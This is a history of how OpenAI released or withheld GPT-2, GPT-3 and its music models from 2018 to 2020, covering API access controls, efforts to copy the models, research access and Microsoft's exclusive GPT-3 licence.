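Fear of misuse best fits the order of events. OpenAI began with the smallest model, watched what people did with it, released the next size, and published everything once little harm had appeared. But OpenAI announced this plan only in May, and it finished in November partly because others had rebuilt GPT-2, which made secrecy pointless. Otherwise, OpenAI might have withheld the largest model for longer, though we can't tell how much longer. In February, OpenAI also wanted to set an example for later models, which is still a safety reason but doesn't depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous.

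The cost of training explains almost nothing about OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Even at $250,000, training would have taken less than half a percent of what the nonprofit spent in 2018, so OpenAI had little money to recoup. Withholding the weights would not have held Google back for long either, because OpenAI had published a paper describing the model and Google was lending students the chips to copy it. OpenAI wanted to speak before Google did, which shaped the announcement, but it could have done so equally well by publishing the whole model in February.

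GPT-2's low cost limited how long anyone could keep the model scarce. After GPT-2, OpenAI's policy staff wanted a way to give researchers access to a model without releasing its weights. OpenAI later offered GPT-3 through an API, which Robin described as a way of following up on "some unfinished business from GPT-2".

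## GPT-3: a paper in May 2020, then paid access through an API

In May 2020, six months after releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger, but did not release the model's weights. On 11 June it announced its first commercial product, an API through which outsiders could use GPT-3.

### What the paper disclosed

GPT-1 usually needed fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples before it could do a new task. GPT-3 could often do one after seeing a few examples typed into its input, as Brown, Mann and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A user could type "sea otter" with its French translation, then "cheese" alone, and GPT-3 would try to continue the pattern. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. GPT-2 had scored 63% on it, and GPT-3 scored 76% without examples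 and 86% with them.

This ability made an API far more useful than it would have been in 2018. Someone who wanted GPT-1 to sort legal documents had to fine-tune it, which required the weights. With GPT-3, they could often get a decent result by describing the task in the input, which works just as well when the model runs on someone else's computer.

The paper explained most of how GPT-3 was made. OpenAI had trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and Brown and colleagues gave the number of layers, width, batch size and learning rate of each. The design was almost the same as GPT-2's. They listed the sources of the training text and how heavily they had used each. The largest was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they had filtered from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They also reported weaknesses, including gender bias. After a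 phrase such as "The detective was a", GPT-3 was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one for 83% of the 388 occupations they tested.

OpenAI did not release the weights of any of the eight models, or the training dataset. Brown and colleagues described two of the dataset's sources, which made up 16% of the training mix, only as internet-based collections of books. Shevlane, who also interviewed OpenAI staff about GPT-3, did not know whether OpenAI withheld the dataset for legal reasons, because much of the text was copyrighted, or to slow down anyone who wanted to copy the model.

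A laboratory with enough money could therefore follow OpenAI's method, knowing that it worked. Connor Leahy, the student who had rebuilt GPT-2, told Shevlane that before GPT-3 most researchers had considered it silly to simply make models bigger. He thought that proving them wrong was potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done, and that almost all the damage happened when the paper came out. Publishing the paper was an odd choice if OpenAI mainly wanted to keep its lead over rich rivals.

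### From a delayed paper to a product

Some people at OpenAI shared part of Leahy's worry. Cameron, the pseudonymous senior employee who described the GPT-2 decision, told Shevlane that GPT-3 had existed for a long time before the paper appeared, and that OpenAI delayed the paper because of "AGI stuff". He did not explain this, but people who worry about AGI usually fear that results like these will speed up work on powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe.

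The delay lasted months, which Cameron said "doesn't really count". He described the wait as tense, because it would be very damaging if another laboratory published first. OpenAI also tried to make the paper unexciting. The paper was full of graphs and analysis and gave little prominence to samples of GPT-3's writing. It was announced on Twitter, without an OpenAI blog post.

The API began separately, in about January 2020, as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers. They had already put GPT-2 on Slack as a chatbot and found that they learned more about a model when more colleagues could try it. Cameron said that people soon realised the tool might be good enough to sell. Referring to the July 2019 agreement with Microsoft, he said that OpenAI had "a slight incentive to try and make some money" and that showing it could do so was good for the relationship.

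This is the most direct testimony that an investor influenced how OpenAI released a model, but it is fairly modest. Cameron called the incentive slight, and in his account Microsoft asked for nothing. He was explaining why OpenAI built a product, not why it withheld the weights, although selling access also gave it a reason to withhold them.

The API needed the publicity that the GPT-3 researchers had tried to avoid for their paper. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July 2020. Their rate rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. Google searches peaked in the same period, nearly two months after the paper. The most popular tweets came from early users of the API who showed GPT-3 writing working software.

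For people who feared a race to AGI, the API undid much of what the dull paper was supposed to achieve. Several safety researchers left OpenAI in late 2020 to start their own organisation. They did not publicly criticise OpenAI, but many onlookers assumed they objected to its commercial incentives and cited the API as the main example.

### Who got in, and what OpenAI could see

OpenAI (2020) started with a private beta, a trial open only to users it had approved. The first included the search company Algolia, the study site Quizlet, Reddit, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute, which studies extremism among other things. Everyone else had to apply. The trial was free for two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). By February 2022 OpenAI was charging 2 cents per 1,000 tokens for the largest model. (Tokens are the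 words and pieces of words in which a language model reads and writes.)

The API returns GPT-3's continuation of the user's text and, by default, the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. Users can make the output more or less predictable and choose among several model sizes. Developers can call the API from their own software, so customers of a game or writing tool may never know that it uses GPT-3.

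Since every request passed through its computers, OpenAI could control use in ways that were impossible with GPT-2. At first it mostly vetted users and threatened to cut off those who used the model for purposes such as harassment, spam or disguised political campaigning. By 18 September, OpenAI had updated its launch post to require a review of every application before it went live. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how risky it was, and how freely people could generate text with it. A tool that could write anything, in any quantity, was much harder to get approved than one with a narrow purpose and a human checking the results.

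OpenAI kept checking applications after approving them. Robin, a member of its policy team, told Shevlane that staff sometimes asked a developer for test accounts and tried to misuse the application. OpenAI also built automatic classifiers, including one for political text that could help it spot election propaganda. It needed them because by March 2021 GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day.

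One success involved AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which GPT-3 continued the player's story. In April 2021 OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players were generating sexual stories about children, and it asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players complained that the filter was clumsy and blocked phrases like "8-year-old laptop". But OpenAI had found and acted on a harmful use that it had not predicted. If the makers had been running a downloaded copy of GPT-3, OpenAI could have asked for a filter but not required one.

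OpenAI's monitoring did not catch Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley. For about two weeks in the summer of 2020, he published self-help articles written by GPT-3 as if a person had written them, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. Porr did not have access to the API himself, but a doctoral student ran his inputs and sent him the results. He stopped because he had made his point. As he told Shevlane, nobody can tell from the text of a self-help article that someone is about to pass it off as their own. The same is true of a lot of propaganda, so OpenAI could catch forbidden content more easily than deceptive uses of harmless content.

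### Why copying GPT-3 took so long

OpenAI's control over access to GPT-3 would have had little effect if anyone could download an equivalent model elsewhere, as they could within about six months of GPT-2's announcement. GPT-3's size was the main protection against this.

During training, a model of this kind needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads. Roughly two of them go into predicting the next token, and four into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens, so:

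175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens × 6 ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

That agrees with the estimate of 3.1 × 10²³ that Shevlane cited.

| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training compute, in operations | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Size of the weights at two bytes per parameter | 0.2 GB | 3 GB | 350 GB |

Training GPT-3 took about 124 times as much compute as training GPT-2. The eight GPUs that trained GPT-1 in a month would have needed about 300 years to train GPT-3. Robin put the cost of GPT-3 in the millions of dollars, whereas the highest estimate for training GPT-2 was $250,000.

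GPT-3 was also too large for the memory of a single GPU. GPT-2's weights took up 3 gigabytes and fit on one. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 GPUs, which have at most 32 gigabytes each, so its weights alone would fill eleven of them. Training needs several times more memory, because the machines must also store the information used to adjust each weight. Engineers therefore have to divide the model among many GPUs and keep them all busy while they exchange results. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that one workshop participant compared this to running a particle accelerator, which takes many people with different skills.

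Leahy ran into both problems. He wanted a public GPT-3 and became a leading member of EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteers trying to build one. He told Shevlane that copying GPT-2 had meant plugging the parts together, but that he could not have copied GPT-3 alone. With "10 hackers in a cave", he said, the engineering was surprisingly manageable.

Getting the computers was harder. EleutherAI started on free chips from the Google scheme that had supported the copies of GPT-2, but Google could not spare enough of them for long enough. By December 2020 the group was ready to give up on a full-sized model. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered to buy GPUs and let EleutherAI train its model on them and give it away. In return, EleutherAI would test the hardware and work out what such models needed. But chips were in short supply worldwide,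 and in April 2021 Leahy said that CoreWeave had ordered hundreds of GPUs and they weren't arriving.

Google's help was controversial even though it had proved insufficient. In March 2021 Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI by then, complained in his newsletter that Google was promoting responsible AI while helping others release models that raised ethical problems, without being accountable for them. A member of EleutherAI replied that the person running Google's program knew exactly what the group was doing.

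EleutherAI had released a model with 2.7 billion parameters by April 2021. It released one with 6 billion that summer and one with 20 billion in February 2022. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that, as far as they knew, the 20-billion-parameter model was the largest of its type with public weights. Training it took twelve servers, according to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models. Because OpenAI had not released its training data, EleutherAI also had to assemble its own, an 800-gigabyte collection of text called the Pile.

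Twenty-one months after the GPT-3 paper, the best-known attempt to copy the model had produced one about a ninth of its size. The delay was much longer than OpenAI had achieved with GPT-2, and longer than Cameron expected. He had called GPT-3's protection "tiny" and thought it might last a year at best.

Companies with plenty of computers had less trouble matching GPT-3. By early 2022, DeepMind, Huawei, Microsoft (working with Nvidia) and a South Korean company had built comparable models and kept them private. Two start-ups, Cohere and AI21 Labs, were selling access to theirs under rules much like OpenAI's. AI21's terms of use sometimes linked the company's own name to OpenAI's Charter, presumably because text had been copied from OpenAI. OpenAI's secrecy thus kept GPT-3 from students, volunteers and small-time criminals, but it could do little to stop the rich and unscrupulous opponent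 Sutskever had feared in 2016 from building a similar model.

It also depended on the other companies not publishing their weights. If any of them had, OpenAI's rules would have bound only the people who chose to use OpenAI. Robin told Shevlane he worried that an open version could undercut the safeguards OpenAI was trying to impose, especially among the least scrupulous users. He also listed ways for OpenAI to keep its customers if that happened, such as offering faster, more reliable service and newer versions of the model.

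### The argument over research access

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, academics complained that they couldn't study it. The API partly addressed this complaint, because OpenAI could let researchers use GPT-3 without giving them a copy. Cameron said that more than 15 universities had joined the academic programme, apparently within a few months of the launch, compared with the four outside groups OpenAI had named for GPT-2. But in September 2020, OpenAI reported tens of thousands of applicants to the programme and said it was starting with "a very limited number of researchers". It required individual approval for API access until November 2021, when it opened sign-up to people in approved countries.

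Shevlane found papers by researchers who had been given access to the API and used it to measure GPT-3's bias against Muslims, test how truthfully it answered questions, and study why some inputs worked better than others. One team argued that OpenAI had exaggerated GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples, because people got its best results after trying many inputs. Outside users also got GPT-3 to write much better code than OpenAI's staff had.

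Critics thought this was still far too little. BigScience, a project organised by Hugging Face to build an open model, objected that researchers had neither the training data nor the versions of GPT-3 saved during training, so they could not find out how an ability had developed. A language researcher whom Shevlane calls Jan made a similar point about GPT-3's most celebrated feature, its ability to do things that nobody had trained it to do. He asked how anyone could be sure, with the dataset secret, that the answer wasn't in the web pages it was trained on.

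In OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues reported that they had tried to remove the questions and answers of standard tests from the training text, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They rescored GPT-3 on the questions they could be confident it had not seen and found little difference on most of the tests. The check was sensible, and they were open about the mistake, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the check.

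The API returned only GPT-3's final predictions, but Leahy wanted to examine the activity inside the network, which he considered the most important part. EleutherAI had found that in its own models, the second-to-last layer contained the richest information about meaning, much of which was gone by the last layer. Nobody could run that experiment on GPT-3 through the API.

His argument for this was about safety. In 2019 he had accepted the case for withholding GPT-2 to set a precedent. By 2021 he thought that nobody knew how to make a very powerful system do what its builders wanted, and that until somebody did, it hardly mattered whether good or bad people had access. On that view, scientists need to look inside large models as soon as possible, and secrecy makes everyone less safe. Someone worried mainly about fraud and propaganda would conclude from the same facts that secrecy makes people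 safer.

OpenAI's staff had two replies. Cameron said that academics couldn't run a model this large anyway, because they would need a cluster of GPUs and some very rare skills, whereas an API let them start straight away. Leahy partly agreed. He said that running GPT-3 would take hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that people were already complaining that they couldn't run EleutherAI's model with 2.7 billion parameters. When Shevlane suggested that an API was in some ways more open than a file nobody could use, Leahy accepted the point.

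Robin replied that people who study the inside of networks did not need the largest model, because so much about the small ones was still not understood. That is reasonable, but it raises the question of why OpenAI did not release the small versions of GPT-3.

### OpenAI's three reasons

In its launch post, OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API instead of open-sourcing the models: selling the technology would help pay for its research, safety and policy work; the models were very hard and expensive to run; and an API made it easier to respond to misuse.

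OpenAI needed money, because GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars to train and it expected later models to cost more. But selling a product was a change of plan. In July 2019 OpenAI had intended to license technology instead. Eleven months later it launched the API, and claimed in the launch post that the API had pushed it to "sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI technology". The claim has some merit, because one general model can serve many customers without OpenAI having to build a separate program for each. It may also have been a way to justify the change of plan.

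The post mentions revenue but not investors. A charity with the same costs could also have sold access to GPT-3 to cover them, although OpenAI had told the tax authorities in 2016 that it planned no commercial products.

The difficulty of running GPT-3 was a good reason to offer an API, but OpenAI could have published the weights too. Small businesses would still have used the API, and anyone with a cluster could have downloaded the model. Cloud companies could also have hosted GPT-3 and rented it to small businesses, perhaps more cheaply, which undercuts OpenAI's argument that only larger companies would benefit without an API. The model costs little to use once somebody has the hardware. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages of text took only a few cents' worth of electricity. So the difficulty of running the model justifies withholding the weights only if OpenAI wanted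 to be the sole host, either for the revenue or for the control.

Misuse is the only one of the three that concerns public safety, and OpenAI's evidence on it was mixed. For the paper, staff monitored forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation. They found a lot of talk about misusing language models after the first release of GPT-2, but fewer experiments since then and no successful uses. They judged the threat from criminals of low or moderate skill "not immediate". Professional analysts they consulted had seen no discernible change in the operations of well-funded groups, such as those backed by governments.

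Similar findings had led OpenAI to release GPT-2's weights. In a later comment to the NTIA, an American government agency, OpenAI wrote that the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish them. In June 2020 it had much the same evidence about misuse but withheld GPT-3's weights.

OpenAI could fairly answer that GPT-3 was a different model from GPT-2. Brown and colleagues called people's difficulty in telling its news articles from human ones "a concerning milestone", and expected future models to be reliable enough to interest criminals. Publishing weights is also irreversible, whereas OpenAI could open an API to a few people and admit more as it learned. The API gave approved users the largest model immediately, while most people had to wait nearly nine months for the full GPT-2. If the aim was to let people use a powerful model while keeping some control over it,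 an API was better than staged release.

Offering GPT-3 only through an API was also plainly better for making money, which makes OpenAI's motive hard to identify. OpenAI had to stop people from getting the model elsewhere both to charge for it and to enforce its rules. Shevlane pointed out that preventing misuse and selling access complement each other, and he allowed that the API might have begun mainly as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as an added benefit.

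OpenAI's limits on the API served both safety and its business. Usage quotas for each customer made it harder to produce propaganda in bulk. They also made it harder to train a rival model on GPT-3's answers, as did showing the probabilities of only five candidates for each token. A copied model would have taken customers from OpenAI, and OpenAI's rules would not have applied to it.

Some of OpenAI's choices did cost it money. It turned away paying applicants who wanted to use the model for political work, adult content or targeted advertising. It also gave academics free access, and one research group used so much that for a couple of weeks it would have ranked as the third-biggest customer. A company interested only in revenue would probably have been less selective, but a young business also has a reputation to protect, and one scandal might have cost OpenAI more than all the advertisers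 were worth. These choices are evidence that OpenAI cared about misuse, but they don't show that it would have published the weights if it had not needed the money.

OpenAI also withheld the seven smaller GPT-3 models, although it had released the smallest version of GPT-2 on the first day. One of the seven had 1.3 billion parameters, fewer than the full GPT-2, which anyone could already download. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up 2.6 gigabytes, so it would have been easy to run. OpenAI did not release the smaller models later either. In April 2025 its chief operating officer described a planned open language model as "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

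It is hard to find a safety reason for withholding the seven smaller versions of GPT-3. They were trained on far more text than GPT-2 and were probably somewhat better, but not in a way that made them an obvious danger. From February 2022 anyone could download EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model, which was larger than any of the seven. A wish to keep the models from rivals doesn't explain it well either, because rivals could rebuild the smaller versions with little compute. The 2.7-billion-parameter version took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days to train, less than twice as much as GPT-2, and EleutherAI released a model of that size within a year of the paper.

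But OpenAI did sell access to small models. API customers could choose among several sizes, and researchers who used the API described one as having about 2.7 billion parameters. The simplest explanation for why OpenAI didn't release these models is that it had started to sell access to them. Or it may have thought they weren't worth releasing, since GPT-2 was already available and the paper's main point was that size mattered. Under either explanation, fear of misuse had little to do with the decision, which makes it harder to believe that misuse was the whole reason for withholding the largest model.

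OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 only through the API, except for Microsoft, which received an exclusive licence to the model in September 2020.

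## Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020

On 22 September 2020, three months after OpenAI announced its API, Microsoft licensed GPT-3 for use in its own products. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, received a copy of the model, while other customers could only send requests to it.

### What Microsoft received

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, announced the deal in a blog post (Microsoft, 2020). He wrote that Microsoft would "exclusively license GPT-3" and use it to build products for its customers, while OpenAI would continue to offer the model through its own API. OpenAI (2020) published a shorter post the same day, which did not use the word "exclusive". OpenAI wrote that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services" and that this would not affect anyone's access to the API.

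A software company that used the API to add document summaries to its word processor would have to send each document to OpenAI, submit its application for review and stay within a quota, and OpenAI could cut off its access. Microsoft could build GPT-3 directly into its own word processor. In Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI’s Astonishing GPT-3 Model*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the licence gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model".

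"Code" is an odd word for this, since the program that runs a language model is useless without the weights. Altman was clearer in an October text message to Musk, quoted in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), saying that OpenAI "gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products". A working copy has to include the weights, but neither company said whether the licence allowed Microsoft to retrain the model or study its inner workings.

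GPT-3's weights were probably already in Microsoft's data centres, because OpenAI had trained the model and ran the API on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. But a cloud company normally can't use its customers' files for its own purposes, so the licence probably changed what Microsoft was allowed to do with the weights more than where they were stored.

Microsoft's exclusive licence most likely meant that OpenAI would not give a copy of GPT-3 to any other company. In the strictest legal sense, an exclusive licence shuts out even the owner, but Microsoft cannot have meant that, because OpenAI went on selling access to GPT-3, as InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) noted. A start-up could still build on GPT-3 through the API, but Amazon could not host the model and rent it to its own cloud customers. Gizmodo thought Amazon was the competitor Microsoft wanted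 to shut out. Anyone with enough money could still train an equivalent model from OpenAI's paper.

An exclusive licence is worth little if the public can download the same weights. OpenAI could not have sold one for GPT-2, which anybody was already free to use, change and sell. So after September 2020 OpenAI probably needed Microsoft's agreement to publish GPT-3's weights, even if it came to think the model was harmless. With GPT-2, it had been free to change its mind after watching for misuse for nine months. Altman did tell Musk that OpenAI kept the "autonomy to release our work ourselves", but his only example was access through the API.

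The two announcements did not give the licence's price or duration, or indicate whether OpenAI's rules against misuse applied to Microsoft's products. Gizmodo asked Microsoft what the exclusivity covered and got no immediate answer.

Microsoft's exclusive rights later extended beyond GPT-3. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly stated that Microsoft still had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. The companies made the licence non-exclusive on 27 April 2026, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

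### Whether the 2019 deal already covered GPT-3

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI named it the "preferred partner" for commercialising technology short of AGI. Accounts differ on whether this arrangement already entitled Microsoft to GPT-3.

Brockman told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would not license anything if doing so was "contrary to the mission". He was defending the deal to a reporter, so he had reason to stress OpenAI's freedom to refuse. But his account fits OpenAI's post of September 2020, in which OpenAI wrote that it "has agreed to license" GPT-3 as part of the existing partnership. That sounds like a new decision made within the partnership.

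GeekWire reported that the 2019 investment came with a commercial licence but did not mention a right to refuse. In his complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, Musk claims that Microsoft's licence includes all of OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies and that the nonprofit's board decides when OpenAI has reached AGI. This is an opponent's allegation, and it describes Microsoft's rights after GPT-4, when the companies had already made further deals.

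The 2019 contract became public at the trial in 2026. It is 36 pages long and defines AGI almost exactly as the Charter does, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Willison wrote that for many years Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. A contract has to define AGI only if one of its terms depends on the definition, so the definition in the 2019 contract is some evidence that Microsoft had general rights from the start. But a right to be first in line for licences could have required the same definition.

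Brockman's description and GeekWire's are compatible if Microsoft had a claim only on technology that OpenAI chose to commercialise. OpenAI could then have kept GPT-3 to itself, but could not have sold it without giving Microsoft a share. If Microsoft's rights were broader, OpenAI had committed GPT-3 to Microsoft ten months before it published the paper, and the decision to withhold the weights in May 2020 was not entirely its own. In that case, the July 2019 deal, not the September 2020 announcement, is the event to compare with OpenAI's release decisions.

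### "The opposite of open"

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, tweeted that the licence "does seem like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) complained that a laboratory meant to benefit humanity was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, suggested the name "ClosedAI", according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk, Others, Criticize Microsoft's Exclusive License for OpenAI's GPT-3*. He also expected the deal to feed a "model arms race".

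OpenAI's assurance that API access would continue did not really answer these critics, who objected to Microsoft's privileges, not to losing access themselves. It also did not help people who had never had access. OpenAI reported tens of thousands of applications for the API, and one Slashdot user wrote that he had been trying to get in since the launch and was willing to pay. He called the assurance "extremely deceptive". That seems too harsh, because OpenAI had promised only that access would continue as before. Altman was less careful when he told Musk that OpenAI could and would continue to provide access "to everyone", although OpenAI required individual approval for another year.

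Altman defended the deal to Musk mainly on financial grounds. He wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise". Musk replied that hypocrisy, real or apparent, would not help OpenAI win, and that it should pick a new name. He later sent Altman a post that listed the licence among Musk's "worst management blunders". Altman replied that OpenAI had finally hired a full-time public-relations person.

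At the trial, Musk testified that Altman had contacted him at once to promise that OpenAI was "staying on mission as a nonprofit", according to *A Musk-Altman spat about Microsoft* (2026). His account is more reassuring than the messages The Verge described, in which Altman wrote about DeepMind, money and the API. Altman may have made the promise in conversation, since Musk had replied that they should talk.

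The charge of hypocrisy is fair if the licence is judged against OpenAI's public statements, but less fair coming from Musk, who had heard something different in private. In May 2016 Brockman told him that Google's policy staff feared OpenAI would make closed AI look wrong. Brockman planned to tell them that OpenAI had no problem with people keeping things proprietary, and that "we may even generate revenue ourselves one day". Four months later OpenAI applied for tax exemption and said it planned no commercial products.

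At a meeting in October 2020, Microsoft executives discussed the perception that the company was "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella said they needed to give thought to Musk's perspective. GeekWire took this from a court order that cites internal notes of the meeting. The notes do not show that the executives agreed with that description. In 2026 Nadella testified that Musk had never come to him with objections, even after the GPT-3 licence, according to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*. His testimony is compatible with the notes, since Musk had complained on Twitter and to Altman.

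"Owning" was an exaggeration. Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that Microsoft had a "significant but not majority" stake, and that it was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it. Musk's word, "captured", is harder to dismiss, because Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider and could block a merger or a change of structure, and OpenAI wanted more of its money. In late October 2020 Altman asked Musk for advice about another Microsoft investment. In February 2021 he wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The line may overstate his eagerness, since people flatter investors during negotiations. The companies closed that deal in March 2021, for up to $2 billion, and the public did not learn of it until January 2023.

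### Whether fear of misuse can explain the licence

One of the three reasons OpenAI had given for offering GPT-3 through an API was that it could respond to misuse. Withholding the weights from the public for this reason is consistent with giving them to Microsoft, because OpenAI was worried about fraudsters and propagandists, and the licence did not give those groups the weights.

The licence can also be defended on safety grounds. Microsoft is a single, identifiable company with security staff and a reputation to lose. OpenAI could sue it for breaking the terms, but could do nothing about a stranger who had downloaded the model's weights. Microsoft was also paying for OpenAI's research, including its safety research. If OpenAI needed billions of dollars, getting them from one accountable partner was less dangerous than publishing the weights and hoping for donations.

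This is a good argument for giving the weights to very few organisations, but it doesn't explain why there should be only one, or why it should be the main investor. OpenAI could have offered GPT-3's weights to a university with a large enough cluster, under the kind of agreement it had used with its research partners for GPT-2. OpenAI might reply that every additional copy could be stolen and that Microsoft's data centres already held the model, but then it could simply have refused to share the model further. Promising Microsoft exclusivity protects it from competitors, but OpenAI could have provided the same protection against fraud without that promise.

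Microsoft's accountability is also hard to judge from outside. OpenAI was reviewing every API customer's application before launch, but neither company announced a similar review of Microsoft's products. Scott wrote that he wanted to realise GPT-3's benefits "responsibly, affordably and equitably" but gave no details. The contract may have contained strict conditions, and if it did, publishing them would have strengthened the case for trusting a single partner.

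The licence also worsened another safety concern, the concentration of power. In the Charter, OpenAI had promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", a passage that Musk's complaint quotes against the licence. GPT-3 was not powerful enough for one company's privileged access to pose much of a threat. But OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 partly to set a precedent for more dangerous models, and by the same reasoning the licence set a precedent for giving the largest investor the weights. Scott himself wrote that realising the technology's benefits would take more than "any one large technology company can bring to bear".

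Competition and cost explain the licence more easily than concern about misuse. In the private messages The Verge described, Altman talked about DeepMind and billions of dollars, even though he was writing to a critic who cared about AI safety and misuse would have been a natural defence. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, had already written to Musk that a laboratory unable to compete seriously with Google might be "helping them out 'for free'" by doing research in the open, because Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and wrote that Karpathy was right, though he was mainly endorsing Karpathy's proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla.

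Microsoft could have bought a licence from a charity, but it could invest in OpenAI only because of the new corporate structure. That investment gave Microsoft a financial stake in OpenAI, and a month after the licence OpenAI was already considering another investment from Microsoft. The stake and the licence do not explain why OpenAI withheld the weights in May 2020, unless it already owed them to Microsoft under the 2019 contract.

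On 1 October 2022, two years after the licence, Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to release a language model with roughly GPT-3's abilities that people could run on their own computers. Willison (2026) reproduced the email from the trial. Altman wanted to release the model "before Stability or someone else does", and thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. By then OpenAI had more than two years' experience of how people misused GPT-3, so it could sincerely have feared a release in 2020 but not in 2022. Discouraging other releases could also be a safety aim, but making it harder for new projects to raise money is a commercial one, and it led Altman to favour releasing a model rather than withholding it.

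## What else OpenAI and other labs released or withheld from 2018 to 2020

On 30 April 2020, about a month before it published the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI publicly released the code and weights for Jukebox, a model that generates music with singing and has more than three times as many parameters as the full GPT-2. By then OpenAI had been running a capped-profit company for over a year and had taken $1 billion from Microsoft, so having investors had not completely stopped it from publishing weights.

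Fear of misuse, pressure from investors and competition can each explain much of what OpenAI did with GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI's other projects and the choices of labs with different owners help distinguish these explanations.

### OpenAI's music models and its Dota 2 team

| Date | Project | Paper | Code | Weights | Public use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | December 2019 | None announced | None announced | Online matches for four days |
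| 25 April 2019 | MuseNet | None at launch | None at launch | None at launch | Online demo |
| 30 April 2020 | Jukebox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Free download |

Jukebox works directly with recorded sound, which is much harder to predict than text. A four-minute song at CD quality has over 10 million time steps, whereas GPT-2 handled about 1,000 at a time. OpenAI's *Jukebox* describes a network that first compresses the sound. At the coarsest level, it replaces every 128 steps with one of 2,048 codes, which reduces the song to roughly 80,000 codes. A second network, with 5 billion parameters, learns to predict the next code much as GPT-2 predicts the next word, and two more fill in the detail. The user can choose an artist and a genre and supply the lyrics.

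Jukebox would have been hard to sell. It took about nine hours to produce one minute of audio, and the results were noisy and lacked repeating choruses. OpenAI showed it to ten musicians, who did not find it immediately useful in their work. The paper *Jukebox* (Dhariwal et al., 2020) offered thousands of unselected samples, which suggests that OpenAI was not trying to make the model look like a finished product.

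Jukebox's potential for misuse was low but not zero. The 2018 report on malicious use had listed voice imitation among the things that might be too risky to publish in full, and Jukebox could crudely imitate the singing of a named artist. Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who both worked on that report, were among those OpenAI thanked for feedback and help with the release. They may have decided that forgers wouldn't use Jukebox because it took nine hours to generate a minute of noisy singing. OpenAI said it was studying bias and intellectual property, but did not mention impersonation.

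A month after releasing Jukebox, OpenAI withheld even the smallest version of GPT-3, which was a fortieth the size of Jukebox's main network. OpenAI was preparing to sell language models, which may explain the difference, since neither danger nor size does.

MuseNet, an earlier music model, only partly fits this pattern. It composes pieces of up to four minutes for ten instruments, but it writes notes instead of producing sound, which is a much smaller task. OpenAI's post *MuseNet* (2019) describes the model as using the same general technology as GPT-2, trained on hundreds of thousands of MIDI files, which record the notes of a piece and when to play them. OpenAI let the public try it on a web page but did not release a paper, code or weights with it. OpenAI asks anyone citing the work to cite the post.

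MuseNet appeared six weeks after OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, while OpenAI was still holding back the larger versions of GPT-2. The program generates music, such as a Chopin nocturne for a pop band, and it is hard to see what harm anyone could do with it, so fear of misuse is a poor explanation for the closed release. A commercial motive is not a much better one, because OpenAI stated that it did not own the music and asked users not to charge for it. *Birth of a Prodigy*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI planned to rework MuseNet after the demo closed on 12 May, with the aim of open-sourcing it, so perhaps the code was not ready.

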